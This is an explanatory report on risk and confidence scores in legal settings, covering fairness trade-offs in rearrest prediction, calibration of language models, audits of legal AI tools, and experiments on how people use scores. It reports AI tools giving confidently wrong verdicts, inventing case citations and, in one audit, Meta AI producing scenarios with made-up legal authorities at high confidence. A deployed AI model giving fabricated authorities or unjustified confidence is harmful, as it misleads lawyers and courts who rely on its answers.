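If a score has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate in two groups, but the groups have different rates of new arrests, its false positive rates must differ. They can match only if the groups have the same rate of new arrests or the high scores are never wrong. A developer could equalize the error rates by adjusting the scores separately for each group, but a score of 60% would then mean a different risk in each group. A court could instead set a different cut-off for each group, but it would then treat some people with the same risk differently. Developers and courts cannot determine from the data which of these approaches is fairest.

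Risk instruments don't use race, but leaving it out does not resolve the problem. They usually include age, and Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out gender can make a tool less accurate, because a tool that treats women like men may overestimate how often women reoffend.

### Why rearrest is a flawed measure of reoffending

The table counts arrests, not crimes. Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two neighborhoods commit a new crime, and that the police arrest three quarters of them in one neighborhood and half in the other. The arrest rates are then 30% and 20%. A tool that predicts exactly those rates is perfectly calibrated for arrests and will pass an audit, although people in both neighborhoods reoffend at the same rate. The difference in arrest rates is also enough to create the conflict between fairness measures.

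Studies that count new convictions also miss unreported crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates. They conclude that the evidence can't yet establish which instruments predict best, or how well an instrument will work outside the place where researchers studied it.

### Where a language model's confidence score comes from

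A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. When a question has lettered answers, the probability of each letter can serve as a confidence score. Free text is harder to score this way because the model may split its probability between phrases that mean the same thing, such as "too late" and "time-barred". Some companies also do not show users the token probabilities.

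Anyone can instead ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models this way on general questions. It graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and any answer with 50% confidence scores 0.25. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of random guesses with calibrated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

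A developer can also ask a model the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the score. If nine out of ten answers are "Satisfied", the score is 90%. This method detects answers that vary by chance, but a model that misreads a document the same way every time will score 100%.

Developers can recalibrate any of these scores if they have enough past questions with known answers. The simplest way is to replace each score with the observed frequency, so that users see 70% if the answers marked 90% were right 70% of the time. Temperature scaling instead divides the model's internal scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, a T of 2 reduces 95% to about 81%. Dividing by a constant leaves yes-or-no answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.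 Recalibration may also fail if a court uses the tool on a different kind of case from those in the past questions.

### Confidence on legal questions

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested ten models on 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case but omits its holding (what the court decided in that case), which the model has to choose from a list. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. The six models that answer in text still picked a holding for 38% to 86% of those passages.

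In a pilot on 1,000 passages, Demir asked one of the six models, GPT-6 Luna, to state its confidence. When the right holding was missing from the options, the model picked a wrong one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91% in those picks. Its expected calibration error was 0.29. The scores still helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones, since discarding answers with less than 90% confidence reduced the wrong picks. But a developer needs to test the model on questions with known answers to find a cut-off that works.

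The other four were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. Two of them had calibration errors of 0.07 and 0.08 in the pilot. In the main test, the most cautious one, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items that had no right one. It also answered "none" in 26% of the items that did have a right holding, while the text-based models did so less than 8% of the time. An attorney using Jev would see fewer wrong citations but would have to look up more cases herself.

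Demir also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, either on Jev's probabilities or on the correct answers. The AUC in the table measures how well a model's probability of "none" separates items that include a correct holding from items that don't.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6% | 0.504 | 0.66 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 0.025 | 0.78 |
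| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 0.023 | 0.89 |

The two trained versions are almost equally well calibrated, but the one trained on correct answers is much better at detecting a missing holding. A vendor that advertised only the calibration error would hide this difference.

Requiring different models to agree also reduced wrong citations. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, the figure fell to 9.4%. This made more work for people, because the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

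### An audit of three chatbots on Indian contract law

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI in early 2026 through their public websites and apps. They wrote 60 short scenarios based on established cases and removed names and dates so that the systems could not simply recognize a famous case. They told each system to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a justice of India's Supreme Court and to give a definitive verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

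The main measure is the high-confidence error rate, the share of all 60 cases in which the tool's verdict was wrong and its confidence was 9 or 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT.

| System | Correct verdicts (of 60) | Average confidence | Errors | Errors with confidence of 9 or 10 | Correct on specific relief (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 9.4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
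| Perplexity | 46 | 8.8 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 9.1 | 19 | 19 | 5 |

The measure combines how often a system is wrong with how confident it is when wrong. ChatGPT has the lowest rate mainly because it made few errors, though more than half of those had a confidence of 9 or 10. All of Meta AI's errors had a confidence of 9 or 10, so a user who double-checked only the answers with lower scores would have caught none of them. With only 60 cases, these rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Meta AI's 31.7%, for example, runs from about 20% to 45%.

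John and colleagues attribute many errors to India's 2018 amendment of its Specific Relief Act, which covers orders to carry out a contract. Courts used to have discretion over such orders, but the amendment made them the normal remedy, with exceptions. Ten of the 60 cases concern this area, and all three systems had their lowest accuracy there. In one case, a buyer had arranged a substitute for a broken contract without giving the required 30 days' written notice, and Perplexity invented a seven-day period. In another, Meta AI treated a question about the amendment's reach as settled, with a confidence of 10, although the Supreme Court had recalled the relevant ruling. The researchers suggest that the many older judgments in the training data outweigh the newer statute.

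The evidence for that explanation is thin. Only five of Meta AI's 19 errors fall in the ten cases on specific relief, so changed statutes cannot explain most of its confident mistakes. Each system got only one more case right in the previous category, on damages and contract terms, than in specific relief. At least one of the ten cases also tests older contract law. John and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the cause and that asking for a definitive verdict from a supreme court justice may have raised the confidence scores.

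After the last case, Meta AI also wrote 30 more scenarios of its own and gave each a verdict, a made-up legal authority and a high confidence score.

### What law students say about checking

The same researchers surveyed a convenience sample of 380 Indian law students. Fake case citations from AI had come up several times for 42.1% of them, occasionally for 36.8% and never for 21.1%. Students who had encountered them several times averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale of how often they check AI answers, while those who never had averaged 2.8. About 82% knew that submitting a fake case to an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings, but 71% said their school had given them no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

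John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after they encounter fakes. It is at least as plausible that students find fakes because they check, since a student who never looks up a case will rarely discover that it does not exist. The survey question was about how often students compare an AI "legal answer" with a textbook or law report, so it did not specifically measure whether they check citations. Students may overstate a habit they know they should have, and the survey did not test whether they could spot an error. It also included no confidence scores, so it can't show whether a score of 9 makes a student less likely to check.

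### Citations to cases that do not exist

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. They looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The requests imitated filings in which courts had found invented citations, so the rates may not apply to other legal work.

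The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known, so a reviewer has more to check and each check takes longer.

Software can do some of this checking, but a failed search does not prove that a case is fake. Liu and colleagues gave models access to CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, and planted errors in excerpts from real briefs. Of the real citations that CourtListener could not find, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error, and in filings with fewer errors, an even smaller share of the warnings would be correct.

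### Real sources that do not support the claim

Searching a legal database before answering makes invented cases less likely, but the tool can still misread the case it finds. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, a version of a Stanford audit, quotes a LexisNexis advertisement promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A link to a real case can satisfy that promise even if the case doesn't support the answer. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender reported this problem with both Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI.

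The Stanford audit, first released as *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), found that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported hallucination rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's tool, and gave Westlaw's longer answers as one reason for the difference. Length alone could have a large effect. If every statement had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, 18% of five-statement answers and 34% of ten-statement answers would contain an error. The published version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), concluded that the tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 but that the vendors had overstated their claims. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the audit predates the companies' later products, CoCounsel and Protégé.

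A newer Stanford audit, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested tools that compare the laws of all 50 states on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. It compared their answers with tables by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, but they made different mistakes. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions in the tables, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions. When asked whether Alaska's statutes let the state recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the law.

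These figures may understate the commercial tools' performance. Westlaw's 300-character limit forced the researchers to shorten the background given with each question. The Department of Labor's lawyers had also missed some provisions. When Afane and colleagues corrected for these omissions, the accuracy of STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, rose from 83% to 92%. They did not make the same corrections for Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, although Lexis+ AI had found two state programs missing from the official tables.

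Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, has since had experienced attorneys review CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks (Alexander, 2026, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*). The tasks come from the company's own benchmark, so the review is not an independent audit.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and a one-line claim about it, then asked whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The models wrongly classed as supported 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address. The second figure ranged from 3.7% to 48.8% across models. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, had been used to build the test, which may have given it an advantage.

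The claims in this test are about precedents, but a tool that looks for cited evidence does a similar task because it must also determine whether a document contains something. The Los Angeles attorney should therefore worry more about a declaration that omits the date of the last payment than about one that gives the wrong date.

### Citations that did not drive the answer

A cited case can exist and support an answer without having influenced it. The model may have produced the answer from patterns in its training data and attached the case afterwards. One test is to remove the case and see whether the answer changes.

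Demir ran a test of this kind on 406 of the court passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 88.7% of the time with the full passage, and 83.5% when Demir deleted the reference to the cited case. When it saw only that reference, it was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The model could often reach the right answer from the passage or from what it had learned in training, and the answer alone does not show which it used.

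Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong, and found cases in which models relied on their training instead of the text. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The description was accurate, but a reader would not find it in the decision, which gave only the section number of the traffic law. Models that accepted the claim had supplied the section's meaning themselves. Neither study tests written explanations directly, so both provide only indirect evidence about whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones.

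Fok and Weld's argument implies that an attorney who checks the cited evidence herself doesn't need to know whether the tool's answer depended on it. But she needs to know this when she uses the citation to predict how the tool will behave. After seeing it quote the declaration in 50 filings, she may expect it to flag a filing that lacks one. If its answers actually depended on the plaintiff company's name, it could mark that company's next filing "Satisfied" with no declaration in the file.

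## Laboratory experiments on risk and confidence scores

An audit can measure how accurate a tool's scores are, but not how people use them. To study that, researchers give people cases with known answers, show the tool's score to only some participants, and compare the two groups' results. Most participants so far have been members of the public doing short paid tasks online.

### Predicting what defendants will do

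Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant read 25 short profiles of criminal defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that each defendant would be arrested or miss a court date if released before trial. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew the outcomes. A random group of 304 participants also saw a risk score.

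The researchers built a model that calculated the score from five facts about the defendant: age, type of offense, and any previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.67, similar to that of the instruments courts use. The researchers graded each prediction as 1 minus its Brier score, so higher grades are better, and paid participants a bonus in proportion to the grade.

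People without the score averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the score alone averaged 0.807. With a cut-off of 50%, the false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it and 10.1% for the score alone. The score therefore helped people, but 64% of those who saw it would have done better over their 25 cases by copying it. Only 24% did better than the score.

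On average, participants moved 61% of the way from the unaided group's estimate to the score. For example, if the unaided group put a defendant's risk at 50% and the score was 30%, people who saw the score would estimate about 38%.

The design made it very hard for participants to beat the score. The profiles contained the five facts used to calculate it plus the defendant's race and gender, so participants knew almost nothing that the model did not use. A judge at a hearing may also learn whether the defendant has a job or a place to live. The experiment shows that people combine a handful of facts less well than a statistical model does, but it didn't test whether a judge's extra knowledge would make up for that.

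### Ways of presenting the score

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen ran a larger experiment to test whether the way the score is presented matters. They asked 1,156 people to make predictions about defendants and 732 others to predict whether borrowers would fail to repay loans. Each participant assessed 40 cases. Some saw the score alongside the profile, some made a prediction before seeing the score, and some learned the true outcome after each prediction.

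The table gives the average grades. The last row is calculated from the share of bad outcomes in each set of cases, 32.3% for defendants and 26.0% for loans.

| Source of the predictions | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with the score, told each outcome afterwards | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| People with the score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
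| The score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| An answer of 30% in every case | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Two other ways of presenting the score made no significant difference. In one, the researchers filled in the score as the default answer, and in the other they listed the facts that had raised or lowered it.

Someone who answered 30% every time would not have distinguished between defendants, like Tool B in the earlier example, but would still have done slightly better than the people who simply saw the score. Participants did not necessarily know how common bad outcomes were, so they could not be expected to choose 30%. But the comparison suggests that a score may help partly by correcting people's sense of the average risk, and not only by helping them tell defendants apart. In a later loan experiment by the same researchers, seeing a score lowered people's average estimate of default risk from 38.5%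 to 24.3%.

Telling people the outcomes made their predictions worse. In the first defendant case, 43% of the people told the outcomes gave the same figure as the score, but over the remaining 39 cases an average of 26% did. Many moved their predictions toward 0% or 100%, apparently because each outcome either happened or didn't. A judge who learns what happened to each defendant she released could also read too much into single outcomes.

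Participants were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the score's. In the first experiment, people who were more confident in their predictions did slightly worse, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their cases. Most participants never saw the outcomes, so they had no way to tell. But those who did see them, in the second experiment, rated the score's accuracy no better. The score's accuracy differed between participants because the same model was scoring different defendants, so even an attentive person would have struggled to detect the differences.

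### Judging before seeing the advice

The people who made their own prediction first did best in both settings, but the advantage was small. In predictions about defendants, they averaged 0.782, compared with 0.774 for those who saw the score from the start.

Much of the improvement over the unaided group came before participants saw the score for the current case. Their first predictions averaged 0.772, while people who never saw any scores averaged 0.750. Green and Chen attribute this difference to training, since each score gave participants an idea of what to expect in later cases. Seeing the score for the current case then raised the average by another 0.010.

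Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the order more directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, using advice that was sometimes plainly wrong. They asked 150 people in Spain to assess three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed toward guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

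One group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a personal verdict. The other group gave a personal verdict first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. In the third case, where the rating was wrong, 66% of the people who gave their verdict before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

That advantage mostly disappeared once the group that judged first saw the rating too. When they had to confirm or change it, only 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

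Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong rating outright, but another 67 chose "medium", which the researchers also counted as wrong. In the group that judged first, 49 people were right at the start and 32 at the end, so at least 17 gave up a correct verdict. Only 10 people in that group ended with the system's answer. A court that counted only how often its staff accepted the tool's answer would therefore miss most of this damage.

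A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, gave a similar result. The researchers removed the ambiguous witness statements, and the system was wrong in three cases. When people saw the wrong advice, 31% of those who had judged first got all three cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that correct advice may be less beneficial than it seems. In their first experiment, people who had seen correct ratings did better on those cases, but the second experiment found no significant difference. But the cases in the second experiment were deliberately easy, so correct advice had little room to help. The results are better evidence of the harm from wrong advice than of the balance of benefits and harms in difficult cases.

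Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a computer program's prediction and then answered again. Participants learned that the program was right 68% of the time, and they changed their predictions in only a minority of cases. Agudo and colleagues think that knowing the error rate and judging first may have limited the program's influence.

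Even if a first judgment does not improve the final one, it gives the court a record of what the reviewer thought before the tool influenced her, which is necessary for measuring how often wrong advice overturns a right answer. Agudo and colleagues go further and propose that the person decide first, the AI give only a second opinion, and another person or a committee examine any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement.

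### Different responses to Black and white defendants

In their first experiment, Green and Chen compared how participants responded to the score for Black and white defendants. When the score was lower than the unaided group's estimate, participants moved about 60% of the way toward it for defendants of both races. When the score was higher, they moved 68% of the way for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants.

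Participants also departed from the score differently for Black and white defendants. They gave a higher figure than the score for 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. They gave a lower figure for 29% and 37%, respectively. These differences would not appear in an audit of the score, because they arose only when people used it.

Double counting is part of the explanation. Participants were more likely to estimate a higher risk than the score when a defendant had more previous arrests and convictions or had missed court before, although the model had already used these facts. Black defendants had longer records on average, so counting the records twice raised their estimated risk more. After allowing for such facts, the researchers found no significant link between race and departures from the score. But race was still significantly linked to how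 far participants followed a score that was higher than the unaided estimate.

In the second experiment, racial differences appeared under every presentation but were smallest among people who predicted before seeing the score. When people saw the score from the start, their average departure from it was 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The gap was 0.6 points among people who predicted first.

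The racial gap in how far people moved toward a higher score fell even more, from 38 percentage points to 7. This comparison is less reliable because Green and Chen measured the movement from different starting points for the two groups. For people who predicted first, they measured from each person's own first prediction, so any racial bias in that prediction would not be counted as a response to the score.

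### Does a score make people care more about risk?

A judge deciding bail must estimate the defendant's risk and weigh it against his liberty and the possibility that he will lose his job if jailed. A score might therefore improve her estimate and also change how much the risk matters to her.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tried to separate these effects in an experiment with 2,140 people. About half dealt with defendants, and the others with applications for government home improvement loans. Within each setting, some people estimated risks and others decided whether to release a defendant or approve a loan. Only some people in each group saw a score.

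The researchers did not ask the same people for both estimates and decisions, because a question about risk might itself make people think more about it. For each defendant or applicant, they instead used the average estimate from the first group as a measure of the risk that people in the second group perceived. They then fitted a curve that gives the chance of detention at each level of perceived risk. With r as the perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, the results for defendants were:

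without the score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60r

with the score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87r

The steeper slope in the second equation means that detention depended more strongly on perceived risk. The score lowered the chance of detention by about 6 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by about 9 points at 60%.

Detention became more likely than release at a perceived risk of about 46% without the score and 45% with it. With the score, people used nearly the same cut-off but separated the cases on either side of it more sharply.

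In the loan setting, people became more likely than not to reject an application at a perceived risk of about 69% without the score and about 52% with it. If they chose this cut-off by comparing how bad each error would be, then without the score they treated refusing a good applicant as about 2.2 times as bad as making a loan that fails, and with the score as only 1.1 times as bad.

This change canceled out the benefit of better estimates. The score greatly lowered people's average estimate of the risk of default, yet they rejected 23.1% of applications with it and 22.1% without it. In the researchers' simulations, rejections would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only people's estimates.

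In the simulations, the change in how people used risk lowered detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Participants did not seem aware of the change. After making their decisions, those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing such decisions on risk.

The method allows other explanations. The people who made decisions may never have thought of risk as a percentage. If the score mainly taught the participants who estimated risk which numbers to give, estimated risk would fall while decisions stayed the same, as happened with the loans. In the bail setting, a score could also make people's perceptions of the same defendant more alike. Decisions would then follow the average estimate more closely even if nobody gave risk more weight. Green and Chen say their data rule out a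 related explanation, that the score merely made people more confident in their estimates.

They also summarize two experiments with legally trained participants. In one, 83 law students chose sentences for hypothetical defendants, and a risk score led them to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. In the other, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave 340 judges short fictional sentencing cases. Including a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poorer defendant and less likely to incarcerate a more affluent one.

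The judges' results matter because judges would use such a tool, though the sentences they gave in the experiment were fictional and had no consequences. Green and Chen point out that neither experiment can show whether the participants gave risk more weight or only changed their view of how risky each defendant was. The vignettes do show that a score can affect judges' decisions about rich and poor defendants in opposite directions.

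### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested whether confidence scores help people decide when to accept a tool's answer. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers on their own, saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in an earlier pilot had answered correctly about 26% of the time.

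The researchers called the advice "calibrated" on eight puzzles, where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They called it "miscalibrated" on seven, where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. On the other five, the advice had medium confidence. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

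The researchers also calculated a ratio for each of two mistakes. The automation bias ratio applies when a participant was right at first and the advice was wrong. It divides the odds of ending with a wrong answer by the odds of keeping the right one. The conservatism ratio applies when the participant was wrong at first and the advice was right. It divides the odds of staying wrong by the odds of switching to the right answer. In both, a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the correct response.

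| Ratio | "Calibrated" puzzles | "Miscalibrated" puzzles | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Conservatism | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 5.96 |

People who had the right answer usually kept it, even when they received wrong advice with a high-confidence label. Under-reliance was the greater problem, because people who had the wrong answer mostly ignored right advice when it had a low-confidence label.

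The last two columns nearly repeat the first two because they describe almost the same advice. Under the researchers' definition, wrong advice always has low confidence on a calibrated puzzle and high confidence on a miscalibrated one. The table therefore shows that people follow high-confidence advice more than low-confidence advice, which helps them when the high-confidence advice is right and harms them when it is wrong.

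The difference between gains of 20 and 2 points in this experiment mixes the effect of calibration with that of discriminating power, which is how well the labels separate right answers from wrong ones. A calibrated tool is wrong on about 20 of every 100 answers to which it gives 80% confidence, but the experiment's definition would count each of those 20 as miscalibrated if the tool labeled 80% as high confidence. Every right answer had a higher label than every wrong one in the eight calibrated puzzles (an AUC of 1), and the reverse was true in the seven miscalibrated puzzles (an AUC of 0).

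A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for telling cases apart, as with Tool B. Improving a legal tool's calibration without improving its ability to tell cases apart is therefore unlikely to produce gains like those in this experiment.

Each participant also saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together, presented as the work of a single system. Of the 15 high or low labels, eight were right and seven were wrong, so the labels were barely informative. The researchers used different puzzles in each category and showed them to everyone in the same order. They acknowledge that differences in difficulty, or learning during the task, may have affected the results.

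Participants rated the calibrated advice slightly more useful, at an average of 2.21 out of 4 compared with 2.09. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when the confidence did not fit the answer. But the label had a much larger effect, as advice labelled high confidence averaged 2.48 and advice labelled low confidence averaged 1.87. A vendor that measured only how useful customers found its tool might therefore be tempted to make it sound more certain.

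### A card game to test alignment

In the card game mentioned earlier, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez kept calibration fixed and varied alignment across 703 participants. Alignment means that a tool's probability and a person's own confidence together track the true frequencies. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the whole pile would be red or black. The participant then saw an AI's probability that the card would be red and could change the guess.

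The AI's probabilities were calibrated by design, but among piles with the same probability, some contained more red cards than the figure implied and others fewer. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the group with the lowest alignment, they made the redder piles look less red and the blacker piles look less black. People's own impressions therefore tended to mislead them in the cases where they could have improved on the AI's number.

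Two other groups saw either a fair sample of the cards or one that exaggerated the true difference. Participants who started with the worse guess ended with the better one more often in these groups than in the low-alignment group, by at least 15 percentage points. This supports the theory that calibration alone is not enough.

But the researchers varied the alignment by changing the quality of people's own evidence. They compared people whose first guesses were equally good or bad, which only partly solves the problem, because someone with misleading cards may also hold on to a bad guess more firmly.

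In a cleaner test, a fourth group saw the same kind of misleading cards as the low-alignment group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI separately for different levels of human confidence. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people made the better final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess was already the better one, but weak otherwise. For a court, a gain of that size might not justify the work of recording every reviewer's confidence.

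### Less effort when the tool is confident

Unlike participants in these experiments, those in a fact-checking experiment could look up the answer, which makes their task more like the Los Angeles attorney's work. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true or false. The screen showed a calibrated probability from an AI system based on GPT-4o and a link to a Google search on the subject. The researchers recorded how long people spent, whether they clicked on the link and whether they said they had used an outside source.

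Participants gave the AI's confident answers too little weight. When the AI was confident, they were right significantly less often than if they had followed it, even though they could also search the web. The researchers attribute at least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers to mistakes in combining the AI's probability with their own knowledge.

The main cause was people's overconfidence in their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people responded to the AI's probability by about the right amount but gave their own evidence too much weight. This suggests that reviewers may need to learn how often their own first impressions are right, rather than be told to trust the tool more. However, the researchers note that an earlier study attributed the problem to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may differ from task to task.

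People also tried less hard when the AI's confidence score was high, even though they then did not fully follow its advice. How hard to work and how far to follow the advice are separate choices. Someone can decide that a high score makes a search not worth the time, and still give a vague memory too much weight in the answer.

It is sensible to put in somewhat less effort when the AI is confident. If a reviewer has 20 files and a calibrated tool is 99% sure about ten of them, she should probably spend more of her time on the other ten. In this experiment, the reduced effort made people's own information only slightly less accurate, and showing them the AI's full probability was still better than hiding it. Agarwal and colleagues note that Dell'Acqua (2022), by contrast, found that people in another setting made better decisions with a less precise AI because they worked harder.

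The danger is greater when a tool's confidence is unjustified, as Meta AI's often was in the audit on Indian contract law. The fact-checking experiment used only calibrated probabilities, so it does not measure that harm.

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to compare ways of dividing the work, and the best was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the uncertain statements to people. Under that arrangement, showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements added almost nothing. If people had to make every decision, they did significantly better with the AI's probability than without it. A simpler version of the probability, with only three possible values, worked about as well as the full range, which suggests that a legal tool may lose little by showing a few broad levels.

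The division of work depends on how good the AI is. The researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People would still handle some of the statements, but the best combination would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The researchers projected this from how people had responded to the older system's probabilities and did not run a new experiment.

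### What carries over to lawyers

Legal training may not prevent these mistakes. Green and Chen cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as other people, and a study in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople did. They argue that laboratory results with risk scores have resembled judges' behavior in real courts. But they also mention evidence that experienced staff can catch some wrong predictions. A research attorney who has read hundreds of debt filings may be far better than a participant in an online study at recognizing when a document looks wrong.

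The short tasks are similar in pace to some legal work. In the first experiment on defendants, half of the participants finished all 25 predictions and the surveys within 12 minutes, or less than 30 seconds per defendant. The Los Angeles attorneys have even less time for each legal requirement. But an attorney may use the same tool for months, while most participants saw no more than 40 cases. This gives her more time to learn where the tool fails, but also more time to get out of the habit of checking it.

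A more serious limit is that the experiments need questions with known answers. Because of selective labels, they can't show how well people would use a score for defendants whom judges usually detain. Researchers also choose puzzles and factual statements with agreed answers, so their results apply more readily to checking whether a declaration is in the file than to deciding whether an old precedent covers new facts.

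The incentives differ too. The bonus in the prediction experiments treated overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike. A judge may face public criticism if someone she releases commits a crime, but she is unlikely to hear about a person she detained who would have caused no trouble. She may therefore accept a high score and override a low one for reasons that the online participants did not have.

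A court could repeat some of these tests with its own staff. For default judgments, it could take closed files, have experienced attorneys establish which requirements each one met, and ask other attorneys to review the files with and without a confidence score. If it also recorded the reviewers' answers before they saw the tool's, it could count how many right answers they changed to wrong ones and how many wrong answers they corrected. Bail decisions would be harder to test this way because the court can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels.

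## Experiments on explanations and quoted evidence in legal review

Quoted evidence lets a reviewer check a tool's answer instead of deciding how much to trust a score. Worledge and colleagues gave law students the Default Assistant to test whether quoted evidence helps.

An audit by Worledge and colleagues gave reason to think that reviewers needed help. Of 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment, 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment.

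### How the Default Assistant finds its quotations

The assistant checks seven legal requirements and breaks each one into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. It first converts the scanned pages into text. For each page it also computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about, so that it can search by meaning. It then handles each question in four steps:

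1. **Retrieve.** The program selects the four or ten pages whose embeddings are closest to the question.
2. **Extract.** A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables on those pages that bear on the question.
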